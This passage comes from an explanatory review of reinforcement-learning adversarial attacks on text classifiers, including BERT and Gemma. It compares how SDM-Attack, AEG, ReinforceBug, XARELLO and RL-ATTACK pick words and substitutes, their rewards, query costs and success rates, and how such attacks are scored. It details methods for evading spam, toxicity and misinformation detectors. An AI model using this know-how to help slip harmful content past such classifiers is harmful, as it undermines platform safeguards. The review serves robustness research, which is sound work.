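Fang and colleagues report that SDM-Attack had the highest attack success rate, with a perturbation rate and semantic similarity comparable to the other attacks. On IMDB, it changed the label of 91.4% of the correctly classified reviews. Its average perturbation rate there was 4.1%, the lowest of the four attacks, and its semantic similarity was 0.82.

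A2T did better than SDM-Attack in one respect on Yelp, changing a smaller share of the words. In its discussion, the paper also reports that A2T led in similarity on Yelp, but its results table does not support this.

Small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one attack in this experiment is better than another. With 1,000 texts, a success rate of 91.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, and slightly more after excluding the texts that the victim had already misclassified. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, because all the attacks faced the same texts. But the margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which affects only SDM-Attack. A second run would produce a different word finder, and because the updates have high variance, the two could differ noticeably.

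SDM-Attack's similarity scores also need careful interpretation. Its reward includes a penalty for lost similarity, so training pushes the word finder towards texts that score well on this measure. TextFooler uses similarity only when it chooses a substitute. Any advantage SDM-Attack has in similarity therefore comes partly from being trained on that measure, which is a good reason to ask human readers as well, as Fang and colleagues did.

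In the film review about Davis, TextFooler changed six of the 18 words. Its perturbation rate was three times that of SDM-Attack, although the paper's discussion describes the difference as only twofold. Both attacks stayed below the 40% limit, so the limit alone doesn't distinguish light edits from heavy ones. However, Fang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, and one sentence can't show how often the gap is this wide.

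### Other victims

Nothing in REINFORCE depends on the victim's architecture, provided that the victim returns probabilities. Fang and colleagues also attacked five other models:

- RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer on more text.
- WordCNN is a convolutional classifier.
- WordLSTM is a recurrent classifier.
- InferSent turns each sentence of an entailment pair into a vector and compares the two vectors.
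- ESIM also judges entailment, but matches the individual words of the two sentences with each other.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the method generalizes beyond BERT. Four of the five victims do not use BERT's design at all, which makes this a meaningful test. However, the word finder has a BERT encoder whichever model it attacks. When the victim is also BERT, the two networks start from similar pre-training, which might help the word finder identify the words that the victim's predictions depend on. The word finder has no such advantage against WordCNN or ESIM.

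### How text length affects running time

The word finder adds one pass through a BERT encoder at each step, but the attack needs no initial ranking. If the victim is a BERT model of the same size, a pass through the word finder takes about as long as a pass through the victim. The comparison below assumes 50 candidates per word and the same number of changes for both methods.

| Text | Words | Changes | Passes with deletion ranking | Passes with a trained word finder |
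|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Davis review | 18 | 2 | 18 + 2 × 50 = 118 | 2 × 51 = 102 |
| An average IMDB review | 215 | 9 | 215 + 9 × 50 = 665 | 9 × 51 = 459 |

The trained word finder uses 14% fewer passes than deletion ranking on the short review and 31% fewer on the long one. The saving grows with text length because deletion ranking needs a pass for every word in the text, while the word finder needs one only for every word the attack changes. When a learned order also leads to fewer changes, each avoided change saves about 50 more passes.

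The saving in seconds is probably smaller. A GPU can process many texts at once, and the versions of a text with one word deleted are all available at the start, so they can be run in a few large batches. The word finder can process the new text only after each substitution is made. SDM-Attack may also have to run GPT-2 and the sentence encoder on every candidate, if it uses the full reward to choose substitutes. TextFooler needs similar computation for its sentence-similarity check, but does not use GPT-2.

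### Limits that the authors admit

Fang and colleagues tested SDM-Attack only on English texts. The attack depends on English resources, including the counter-fitted word vectors, the part-of-speech rule and the list of stop words. Using it in another language would require equivalents of these and a new encoder. In a highly inflected language, a substitute would often also need a different ending to agree with the surrounding words, and a list of synonyms does not provide that.

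They also acknowledge that most of their experiments used BERT as the victim. On all six datasets, the victim only has to choose among a few labels. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks on the much larger language models that many developers now prompt to classify text.

The SDM-Attack paper describes the training as unstable. This is consistent with its algorithm, which subtracts no baseline and estimates updates from sampled attack paths, though the small changes in BERT's many weights could also contribute. The paper does not test whether adding a baseline would make training more reliable.

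## How have other reinforcement-learning attacks been built?

SDM-Attack learns only which word to change next, and a fixed rule chooses the substitute. Other attacks learn to choose the substitute, learn both choices, or rewrite the whole text. They also differ in whether they learn from many texts or start over for each one, and in how much information they need from the victim model.

### Rewriting the whole text

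*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) presents an attack that can do more than substitute words. Its Adversarial Examples Generator (AEG) is an encoder-decoder, a pair of networks of a kind then common in machine translation. The encoder reads the original text, and the decoder generates a new one word by word from left to right. A second decoder can generate a word letter by letter, so AEG can also produce misspellings.

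Training has three parts:

1. AEG learns to paraphrase and misspell from 5 million pairs of texts. The pairs come from paraphrase collections, with random character changes in up to 10% of the words. In one example, "movie was good" becomes "film is gud".
2. An attention layer, which gives each word of the input a weight, learns to imitate the victim's predictions. The weights indicate which words the victim relies on, and the decoder uses them to decide where to make changes.
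3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise a reward.

For the last part, Vijayaraghavan and Roy used self-critical sequence training, a variant of REINFORCE that other researchers had developed for image captions. AEG writes two versions of each text. For one version, $y'$, it draws each word at random from its current probabilities. For the other, $\hat{y}$, it always takes the likeliest word. Training then lowers the loss

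$$L = -\big(r(y') - r(\hat{y})\big) \sum_j \log p(y'_j \mid y'_{<j}, x)$$

where $r$ is the reward for a whole text. The random version becomes more likely if it earns more than the other version, and less likely if it earns less. The reward of $\hat{y}$ thus serves as the baseline that SDM-Attack lacks. It adjusts to the difficulty of each text and costs only one extra query.

The reward is a weighted sum:

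$$r(y') = 1 \cdot \big(1 - P(y \mid y')\big) + 0.5\, R_S + 0.25\, R_L$$

$P(y \mid y')$ is the victim's probability for the true label $y$. $R_S$ measures similarity in meaning, and $R_L$ measures similarity in spelling. A separate trained network computes each score. Suppose the random version lowers the true label's probability to 0.30 and has similarity scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Its reward is 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 1.25. If the other version earns 1.10, the difference of 0.15 makes every word of the random version more likely, including the words that AEG copied.

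This reward has no bonus for changing the predicted label. With two classes, lowering the true label's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the predicted label but adds only 0.10 to the reward, the same as lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85.

The victims were two convolutional networks, one taking words as input and the other characters, and neither was a pre-trained language model. The table gives the relative fall in each victim's accuracy, which corresponds to the attack success rate. DeepWordBug is an older attack that misspells the words it ranks as most important.

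| Attack | IMDB reviews, word-level victim | AG's News, character-level victim |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Translation into German and back | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| AEG without reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 33.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| AEG | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled AEG's success rate on both datasets. On IMDB, the full attack lowered the victim's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%. The version without reinforcement learning had no reward for fooling the victim, so the comparison shows that such a reward helps. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the order of changes, because AEG always writes from left to right.

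Vijayaraghavan and Roy also asked crowd workers to judge 100 of the texts that fooled the classifier. The workers chose the original sentiment label 94.6% of the time, but rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Two attacks from 2024 also use reinforcement learning to train a network that paraphrases whole texts. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), the baseline is the average reward of several paraphrases of the same text. A paraphrase fails if a separate entailment model gives a probability of 0.2 or more that it contradicts the original. Another rule targets phrases such as "however" at the beginning or end, because the network can use them to soften a text regardless of its true class. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) instead rewards a paraphrase for implying the original and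 being implied by it, as well as for confusing the classifier.

### A separate policy for each sentence

The soft-label attack that Zang and colleagues published in 2020 only substitutes words and learns a new policy for every text. For a sentence of $m$ words, it initially chooses each word with probability $1/m$. If a word has $n$ candidate substitutes, it initially chooses each one with probability $1/n$, so the first round of substitutions is completely random.

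After each round that fails to change the label, REINFORCE adjusts both sets of probabilities, using the total drop in the true label's probability as the reward. The learning rate is 0.2 for choosing words and 0.5 for choosing substitutes. A sentence with 20 words and 50 candidates per word needs 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 probabilities, whereas SDM-Attack's word finder has a BERT encoder with about 110 million parameters. The small policy is quick to update, but the attack discards it after each sentence.

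Zang and colleagues compared this attack with PWWS and with soft-label versions of the genetic-algorithm and particle-swarm attacks. In each comparison, both attacks used the same candidate substitutes. They tested the attacks on ALBERT for film-review sentiment, XLNet for news topics, RoBERTa for entailment, and a commercial sentiment service from Microsoft. The table gives the average number of queries per text in the soft-label setting.

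| Attack | ALBERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 366 | 640 | 228 | 28 |
| Learned attack, same candidates | 84 | 78 | 48 | 18 |
| PWWS | 101 | 173 | 86 | 100 |
| Learned attack, same candidates | 93 | 153 | 47 | 58 |
| Particle swarm | 178 | 212 | 72 | 65 |
| Learned attack, same candidates | 81 | 93 | 39 | 54 |

The learned attack used fewer queries in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the other attack. When attacking ALBERT, it used less than a quarter as many queries as the genetic algorithm but only 9% fewer than PWWS. The comparison with PWWS matters most for the question of order because PWWS uses a static ranking.

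Zang and colleagues stopped each attack after 1,000 queries, or 300 for the commercial service. If the average query counts include failed attacks, as the definition of the measure suggests, they also depend on how often an attack fails. A 5% failure rate, with 1,000 queries per failure, would add 50 queries to the average. Part of the learned attack's lead may therefore come from failing less often. It had the highest success rate against every victim model, although all the attacks had low success rates when the query limit was very small. Human judges found that its altered texts kept their original labels about as often as those from the other attacks.

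The hard-label version of the attack starts from a policy trained on other texts. Zang and colleagues also tried this with the soft-label version, but found the improvement marginal compared with the extra computing time. This is a reason to doubt that SDM-Attack's hours of training are worthwhile when the victim returns probabilities. However, they trained only a small network on top of a frozen BERT, while SDM-Attack also trains the encoder and may learn more from the same texts.

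### One policy for a whole collection

ReinforceBug, which Sabir and colleagues introduced in 2021, attacks many texts at once. Its agent chooses from a list of words that matter to the victim across the whole collection. The importance of a word $w$ is the average relative change in the victim's probability for the true label when the attack deletes the word:

$$I_w = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\big|P(y_i \mid x_i) - P(y_i \mid x_i \setminus w)\big|}{P(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

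The sum covers the $k$ texts that contain $w$, and $x_i \setminus w$ is text $x_i$ without that word. Every frequent word with a score above zero goes on the list. Because the formula uses absolute values, almost any frequent word qualifies, so the agent still has to learn which to attack and in what order.

An action has three parts: a word, a type of edit and a particular replacement. Some of the 14 types of edit replace a word with a synonym. Others add, drop or swap a letter, put a related word next to the original, or turn "August" into "Aug". When the agent edits a word, the attack tries the change in every text that contains the word and that the victim still classifies correctly. It keeps the change only in texts where the true label's probability falls. The agent can therefore start with a weak edit that sets up a stronger one, but not with an edit that temporarily raises that probability.

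ReinforceBug uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method with two networks. The actor gives each possible action a probability, and the critic predicts the return from the current state. The difference between the actual return and the critic's prediction is the advantage $A$. It plays the role of the return minus a baseline in REINFORCE, and an action becomes more likely if its advantage is positive. In its usual form, PPO maximises

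$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a successful action that had a probability of 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12 until the agent has collected new data. This prevents one lucky episode from changing the policy too much. A mask rules out words that the agent has already edited.

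The reward depends on whether the text has fooled the victim yet:

- Until then, a successful edit earns the relative drop in the true label's probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 earns 0.33.
- Once that probability is below a fixed threshold, the reward increases with the total drop and the similarity to the original. It decreases with the shares of spelling errors, grammar errors and changed words.

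ReinforceBug then averages the reward over the texts that the action altered, so an action that fools the victim on five of ten texts earns roughly half as much as one that edits a word found in only one text and fools the victim on it. The reward for a single step does not favour common words, although editing them is the quickest way to fool the victim on a large collection of texts.

Sabir and colleagues attacked recurrent and convolutional networks trained for four tasks. They compared ReinforceBug with TextFooler and with TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with similar words. These are the success rates on the texts that ReinforceBug trained on:

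| Task | TextFooler | ReinforceBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in Enron e-mails | 22.3% | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Spam on Twitter | 12.7% | 15.0% | 66.0% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 33.8% | 39.4% | 44.9% |
| Toxic comments | 21.0% | 31.2% | 42.1% |

ReinforceBug ranked second of the three attacks on every task. Sabir and colleagues report that it beat TextFooler by more than 10% on average, but the average lead across these four results is only about 7 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from ReinforceBug's wider choice of edits. TextFooler relies on synonyms, which are hard to find for the slang and misspelled words in tweets.

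TextBugger had higher success rates, but 26% of the words in the tweets it altered were misspelled, compared with 4% for ReinforceBug. TextBugger also changed 98% of the web addresses in tweets, and TextFooler changed 99%, while ReinforceBug never edits them. A spam message with a broken link is useless to the spammer, so many of TextBugger's and TextFooler's successes would have no practical value.

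### Scoring each word and substitute together

XARELLO, the 2024 attack on misinformation detectors, learns the value of every pair of word position and candidate substitute. Its network picks the word and the substitute together, so each step takes one query to the victim, whereas SDM-Attack chooses a word first and then queries the victim on up to 50 candidates.

The method is deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value $Q(s, a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$. Przybyła and colleagues built the network as follows:

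1. A BERT encoder turns each token of the current text into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. For each of a token's 20 candidates, the network attaches the candidate's own word vector, which has 300 numbers.
3. A small layer reduces the resulting 1,068 numbers to 8.
4. A final layer turns these 8 numbers into a single value. The network has two such layers and uses one or the other depending on the victim's original label.

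The encoder runs only once per step, and the added layers have 8,570 parameters. This makes it practical to score every possible substitution at each step, even in a long text.

During training, the network moves its estimate for each substitution towards the target

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose that one substitution lowers the true label's probability by only 0.05, but the next one can then change the label for a reward of 1. Its target is 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. Another substitution lowers the probability by 0.30, but the best action after it has a value of only 0.20, which gives a target of 0.40. The network would learn to prefer the substitution with the smaller immediate effect. SDM-Attack can make this kind of choice between words but not between the candidates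 for a word.

Looking ahead to later rewards may have contributed little. In a small trial on propaganda sentences, Przybyła and colleagues compared a discount factor of 0, with which the network considers only the immediate reward, to one of 0.5. They also varied other settings, and the results changed little.

Q-learning can also reuse old experience. Its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did next, so steps from an earlier policy remain useful. REINFORCE would need a correction to learn from such steps. XARELLO keeps up to 4,000 past steps and draws 16 of them at random for each update. All of its actions are random at the start of training, and the random share falls to 10% over the first 30% of training.

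After training, Przybyła and colleagues freeze the network and use it to attack new texts. The attack makes ten attempts of up to 5 steps, then five of up to 10, two of up to 25 and one of up to 50. Each attempt starts from the original text. This allows 200 queries in total, or 1,000 for the tasks with long texts. A frozen network would make the same choices on every attempt, so the attack lowers the value of substitutions it has already tried on the text. At this stage the attack needs only the victim's label, because the network chooses each substitution without using the reward.

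The table compares BERT-Attack with XARELLO before and after training. It shows the share of texts on which each attack changed the victim's answer, and the average number of queries. Gemma is a language model from Google, and the version used here has 2 billion parameters.

| Victim and task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained | Queries, BERT-Attack | Queries, trained XARELLO |
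|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, propaganda | 69.7% | 76.9% | 96.2% | 80 | 30 |
| BERT, fact-checking | 77.0% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 147 | 7 |
| BERT, rumours | 43.9% | 33.3% | 43.6% | 774 | 632 |
| BERT, partisan news | 96.5% | 56.0% | 58.3% | 648 | 564 |
| Gemma, propaganda | 72.4% | 89.9% | 98.6% | 78 | 15 |
| Gemma, fact-checking | 83.2% | 90.4% | 99.5% | 192 | 7 |
| Gemma, rumours | 72.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 703 | 539 |
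| Gemma, partisan news | 90.5% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 943 | 374 |

On the short texts used for propaganda detection and fact-checking, XARELLO succeeded more often than BERT-Attack and used far fewer queries. On rumour threads and news articles, BERT-Attack did at least as well against both victims, and usually much better. But against a third victim, a smaller recurrent network, XARELLO had a success rate of 97.3% on rumours, compared with 79.0% for BERT-Attack.

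The untrained version fooled the victim on 77% to 90% of the short texts, even though its network had learned nothing about the victim. Much of the success on short texts therefore comes from making many attempts with loosely chosen candidates. Training still greatly reduces the number of queries. Against BERT, it cut the average from 90 to 30 on propaganda and from 74 to 7 on fact-checking.

XARELLO did better against Gemma than against the smaller BERT. Its scores, which multiply success by similarity of meaning and spelling, averaged 0.58 against Gemma and 0.46 against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small to fine-tune such a large model well, but they leave open whether very large models have a more basic weakness.

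XARELLO's candidates are the tokens to which BERT assigns a high probability at each position. They include pieces of words, and nothing ensures that they mean the same as the original. When Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful attacks on the propaganda detector, they found many non-words. The attack turned "worsen" into "badn" and "credibly" into "nowredibly". It also replaced "injustice" with "work" in "that type of injustice", which removes the accusation that may have made the sentence propaganda. The success rates therefore include texts that a careful reader would reject or label differently.

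Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) later noted in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that XARELLO's approach may not work if a platform updates its classifier often. Their new attack uses large language models to rephrase parts of the text and a beam search to combine the changes, with no reinforcement learning.

### Learning only the substitutes

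RL-ATTACK, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, divides the task in the opposite way to SDM-Attack. It selects positions using a static ranking by deletion and trains a network to propose the substitutes. The network is a BERT model with its original layer for predicting masked words. Only part of that layer is trained, about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters, and the rest of the model is frozen.

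The general reward combines the attack's effect with the similarity between the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \text{Sim}(x, x')$$

Chen and colleagues considered three versions of $r_{\text{adv}}$. In the table, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the true label's probabilities before and after the attack, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The last two columns give the reward for an attack that lowers the probability and for one that raises it.

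| Version | Formula | 0.90 falls to 0.60 | 0.60 rises to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain drop | $P_0 - P_1$ | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Sigmoid of the drop | $\sigma(P_0 - P_1)$ | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Drop weighted by initial confidence | $P_0 (P_0 - P_1)$ | 0.27 | −0.06 |

The sigmoid version is poorly suited to training with REINFORCE without a baseline because its reward is always positive. Even a substitute that makes the victim more confident in the right answer becomes more likely after its own update. The weighted version gives a larger reward for the same drop in confidence when the victim was more confident at the start.

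In the entailment experiments, Chen and colleagues used the plain drop with $\alpha = 1$. This gives the similarity term a weight of zero, so the network gets no reward for preserving the meaning. They found no setting notably better than the others.

Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. RL-ATTACK changes up to three tokens of the hypothesis and tests up to 40 substitutes for each. It keeps the substitutes that lower the true label's probability most and stops when the classifier's predicted label changes. The untrained version runs the same search with BERT's ordinary word predictions. The table gives the post-attack accuracy of a BERT classifier, with the average number of queries in brackets. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as its training data (matched) and one with other kinds (mismatched).

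| Dataset | RL-ATTACK | Untrained version | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 5.7% (16) | 4.0% (60) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 7.9% (19) | 9.6% (78) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 7.0% (24) | 8.3% (86) |

The untrained version is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same ranking of positions and the same search. Training lowered the remaining accuracy by only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, because the untrained attack already succeeded on nearly every text. But the trained attack succeeded on 62% to 70% of the texts where the untrained one had failed. Training also halved the number of queries on the mismatched test set, but barely changed it on the matched one.

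The comparisons with older attacks are weaker evidence. BERT-Attack's 7.9% on MNLI matches the figure Li and colleagues reported in 2020, so it may come from their paper rather than a new test on the same victim. RL-ATTACK also has more freedom because it is not limited to near-synonyms and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, has no explicit constraint on grammar.

This freedom is a particular problem in entailment, where one word can change the correct answer. Suppose the premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A person is asleep". If an attack replaces "asleep" with "awake", the classifier should change its answer from entailment to contradiction. This would count as a successful attack, although the classifier made no mistake. The average similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.73 can't show how often this happens, because sentences with opposite meanings can still score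 as similar.

### What each attack learns

A substitution requires choosing which word to change ("position" in the table) and what to put in its place ("substitute"). SDM-Attack and RL-ATTACK each learn one of these choices, while the other four attacks learn both.

| Attack | Method | What it learns | Learns from | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEG (2019) | Self-critical sequence training | Position and substitute, by rewriting the text | Many texts | Probabilities in training, none to write a new text |
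| Zang and colleagues (2020), soft-label | REINFORCE | Position and substitute | Each text separately | Probabilities |
| ReinforceBug (2021) | PPO | Position, type of edit and substitute | A whole collection at once | Probabilities |
| SDM-Attack (2023) | REINFORCE | Position | Many texts | Probabilities |
| XARELLO (2024) | Deep Q-learning | Position and substitute | Many texts | Probabilities in training, then only labels |
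| RL-ATTACK (2026) | REINFORCE | Substitute | Many texts | Probabilities |

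## How are success, number of changes and meaning traded against one another?

All the attacks described so far try to change the label with few substitutions and little loss of meaning. These aims conflict, because an attack that is allowed to change more words or use looser synonyms will fool the classifier more often. Researchers therefore need a rule for how much lost meaning an extra success is worth. Four kinds of rule are common, and they can rank the same two attacks differently.

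### Four ways to combine the aims

Hard limits reject any text that strays too far from the original. With a maximum perturbation rate $p$ and a minimum similarity $s$, a text counts as a success only if

$$F(x') \neq F(x), \quad \text{Pert}(x, x') \leq p \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(x, x') \geq s$$

A flawless text and a barely acceptable one then count the same. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, also object that the limits are hard to choose. Nobody knows how many words of a credible news article an attacker can swap before the article stops being credible.

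A weighted sum lets a gain on one aim make up for a loss on another. SDM-Attack's reward has this form, and so does RL-ATTACK's, which gives $r_{\text{adv}}$, the reward for fooling the classifier, a weight of $\alpha$ and similarity a weight of $1 - \alpha$. Another example is the reward in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*:

$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - P(y \mid x')\big) + 0.5\, \text{MI}(x, x')$$

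$\text{MI}$ is mutual implication, the average probability that each text implies the other. A text that fails to fool the classifier still receives this part of the reward. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.95. The unchanged original text receives about 0.025 + 0.5 = 0.525. A paraphrase that changes the label by lowering this probability to 0.40, but has a mutual implication of 0.40, receives only 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50.

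A product score avoids this, because a zero on any factor makes the whole score zero. Przybyła and colleagues built one into BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}$$

$\text{Con}$ is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 otherwise. $\text{Sem}$ is a score between 0 and 1 from BLEURT, a network trained to compare the meaning of sentences. $\text{Char}$ compares the spelling:

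$$\text{Char} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

Here $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the number of characters in $x$. In a text of 100 characters, changing "film" to "films" gives a spelling factor of 0.99, and changing it to "movie" gives 0.95. The factor therefore favours misspellings and small changes of word form over true synonyms. The final score is an average over all the attacked texts, including the failures.

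The fourth approach doesn't combine the aims into one number. Let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be the measures, each arranged so that higher is better. Attack $A$ dominates attack $B$ if

$$m_j(A) \geq m_j(B) \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and } m_j(A) > m_j(B) \text{ for at least one } j$$

The Pareto front is the set of attacks that no other attack dominates. Choosing among them requires a judgement about which aim matters more.

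### Two attacks, opposite rankings

This example compares two invented attacks on the same 100 texts. The heavy attack fools the classifier on 90 texts, changing 20% of the words in each. Its successful texts have a similarity of 0.60 and a spelling score of 0.85. The light attack fools the classifier on 60 texts, changing 8% of the words in each, and its successful texts have a similarity of 0.85 and a spelling score of 0.95. When either attack fails, it returns the original text. The weighted sum is the one used in RL-ATTACK, with $r_{\text{adv}}$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The product uses the same similarity for $\text{Sem}$.

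| Rule | Heavy | Light | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40% of words changed, similarity at least 0.5 | 90% | 60% | Heavy |
| At most 10% of words changed, similarity at least 0.8 | 0% | 60% | Light |
| Weighted sum, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.770 | 0.755 | Heavy |
| Weighted sum, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.744 | 0.786 | Light |
| Product without the spelling score | 0.540 | 0.510 | Heavy |
| Product with the spelling score | 0.459 | 0.485 | Light |
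| Pareto front | on it | on it | neither |

The ranking of real attacks also depends on whether they are compared by success rate or BODEGA score. On news articles, Przybyła and colleagues found that TextFooler changed the classifier's decision on 77% of texts and BAE, an attack that replaces and inserts words using BERT, on 60%, but BAE had the higher BODEGA score (0.36 against 0.34). SCPN, which paraphrases whole texts, changed 82% of the decisions but scored 0.00 because its output had almost nothing in common with the originals.

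Their results for propaganda sentences also show that a Pareto front becomes less useful for ruling out attacks as measures are added, because a weak attack has more chances to be best at something. When only success and similarity of meaning are measured, four of the eight attacks (DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack, PWWS and a genetic algorithm) are on the front. Adding the number of queries as a third measure puts TextFooler and SCPN on the front too, so it rules out only two attacks.

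### Why easy texts improve the averages

Perturbation rate and similarity are usually averaged over successful attacks only, which improves the scores of an attack that fails on every difficult text. For example, if 50 of 100 texts are easy to attack and 50 are hard, an attack that succeeds only on the easy texts is scored on those 50 alone.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on easy texts | 50 | 50 |
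| Words changed and similarity there | 6%, 0.80 | 5%, 0.82 |
| Successes on hard texts | 0 | 40 |
| Words changed and similarity there | – | 15%, 0.60 |
| Average over all successes | 6%, 0.80 | 9.4%, 0.72 |

Attack B is better on the easy texts and succeeds on most of the hard ones, but both of its averages are worse. Comparing the attacks only on texts where both fooled the classifier would remove this distortion. Counting failures as zero, as BODEGA does, would also remove it.

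The gradient-based attack A2T sometimes changes fewer words than SDM-Attack and preserves more of the meaning. On AG's News, A2T changed 13.5% of the words with a similarity of 0.57, while SDM-Attack changed 15.3% with a similarity of 0.53. But A2T succeeded on only 53.7% of the texts, against 77.9% for SDM-Attack. Fang and colleagues conjecture that A2T can only fool the classifier on the simpler texts, which would explain its better scores on the other two measures.

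The figures are consistent with this. Suppose that SDM-Attack fooled the classifier on every text that A2T did, with the same averages there. Its remaining successes, 24.2% of the texts, would then need an average perturbation rate of

$$\frac{77.9 \times 15.3 - 53.7 \times 13.5}{24.2} \approx 19.3\%$$

and an average similarity of about 0.44. Both are plausible for harder texts, but the paper reports no comparison on shared successes that could confirm the conjecture. On MR, SNLI and MNLI, SDM-Attack had both a higher success rate than A2T and a lower perturbation rate. The bias works against SDM-Attack in these cases, so its advantage in perturbation may be larger than it looks.

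Tests with different query limits give more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler on AG's News with at most 100, 200 and 300 queries per text. Its success rate rose from 16.1% to 36.2% and then 55.9%, while its perturbation rate rose from 6.3% to 10.2% and then 14.4%. TextFooler makes no random choices, so raising the limit doesn't change the attacks that had already succeeded. The texts it fooled only with the second hundred queries must therefore have needed changes to about 13% of their words on average, and those it fooled only with the third hundred about 22%.

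Guo and colleagues leave an attack out of their comparisons of text quality if its success rate is more than 20 points below the others. That rule would exclude A2T on AG's News, so its gentler edits there should not count against SDM-Attack.

### Do the reward weights do the work?

The entailment tests of RL-ATTACK give reason to doubt that training with a penalty for lost similarity teaches an attack to preserve meaning. In these tests, Chen and colleagues gave similarity no weight in the reward and allowed only three changes. The table shows the average similarity, with the perturbation rate in brackets.

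| Dataset | RL-ATTACK | Untrained version | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.65 (5.1%) | 0.60 (6.0%) | 0.45 (18.5%) | 0.40 (12.4%) |
| MNLI, matched | 0.70 (3.2%) | 0.58 (4.5%) | 0.57 (15.2%) | 0.55 (8.8%) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.73 (3.0%) | 0.63 (4.2%) | 0.58 (14.6%) | 0.53 (4.6%) |

RL-ATTACK had the highest similarity on all three test sets, although it was not rewarded for similarity. Even the untrained version scored above TextFooler and BERT-Attack, so training can't be the main reason. The limit of three changes is a more likely explanation. Training did raise similarity by a further 0.05 to 0.12, probably because the trained attack found effective substitutes sooner and stopped after fewer changes.

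RL-ATTACK's lead over the older attacks may come partly from how the measures were calculated. SNLI sentences average eight words by Fang and colleagues' count, so changing one word is a 12.5% change. RL-ATTACK changes only the hypothesis, so its rate of 5.1% makes sense only if the word count also includes the premise. If the similarity score also covers both sentences, the unchanged premise raises it. The figures for TextFooler and BERT-Attack may cover the hypothesis alone. The trained and untrained versions presumably use the same calculation, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

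The penalties in SDM-Attack may still be useful, because its much looser limit of 40% leaves more room for the reward to influence the result. A run without the penalties would show how much they contribute, but Fang and colleagues don't report one.

### A reward that enforces the limits

Roth and colleagues put hard limits inside the reward in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. Their attack paraphrases whole sentences, so a limit on the number of changed words would make little sense. The reward for a paraphrase is

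$$r = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\, \delta\, V)\big)$$

where $V$ is the fall in the true label's probability. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets five constraints and 0 if it breaks any of them. Besides the rules against contradictions and added contrast phrases, these are:

- a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the sentence embeddings;
- a probability of at least 0.5, according to a language model, that the sentence is acceptable English;
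- a length within 30 characters of the original.

A fall of 0.10 in probability gives a reward of 3.5 if the paraphrase is valid and zero if it is not. The reward reaches its maximum of 10 once the probability has fallen by 0.286. With two classes, a fall from 0.95 to 0.66 gives the full reward without changing the label, so the cap removes the incentive to push a confident classifier across the threshold. A separate penalty keeps the network close to the paraphraser it started from.

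The attack generates 48 paraphrases of each text and succeeds if at least one is valid and changes the label. With beam search, training still raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the paper's tables, but the text has 61.9% and 82.0%.

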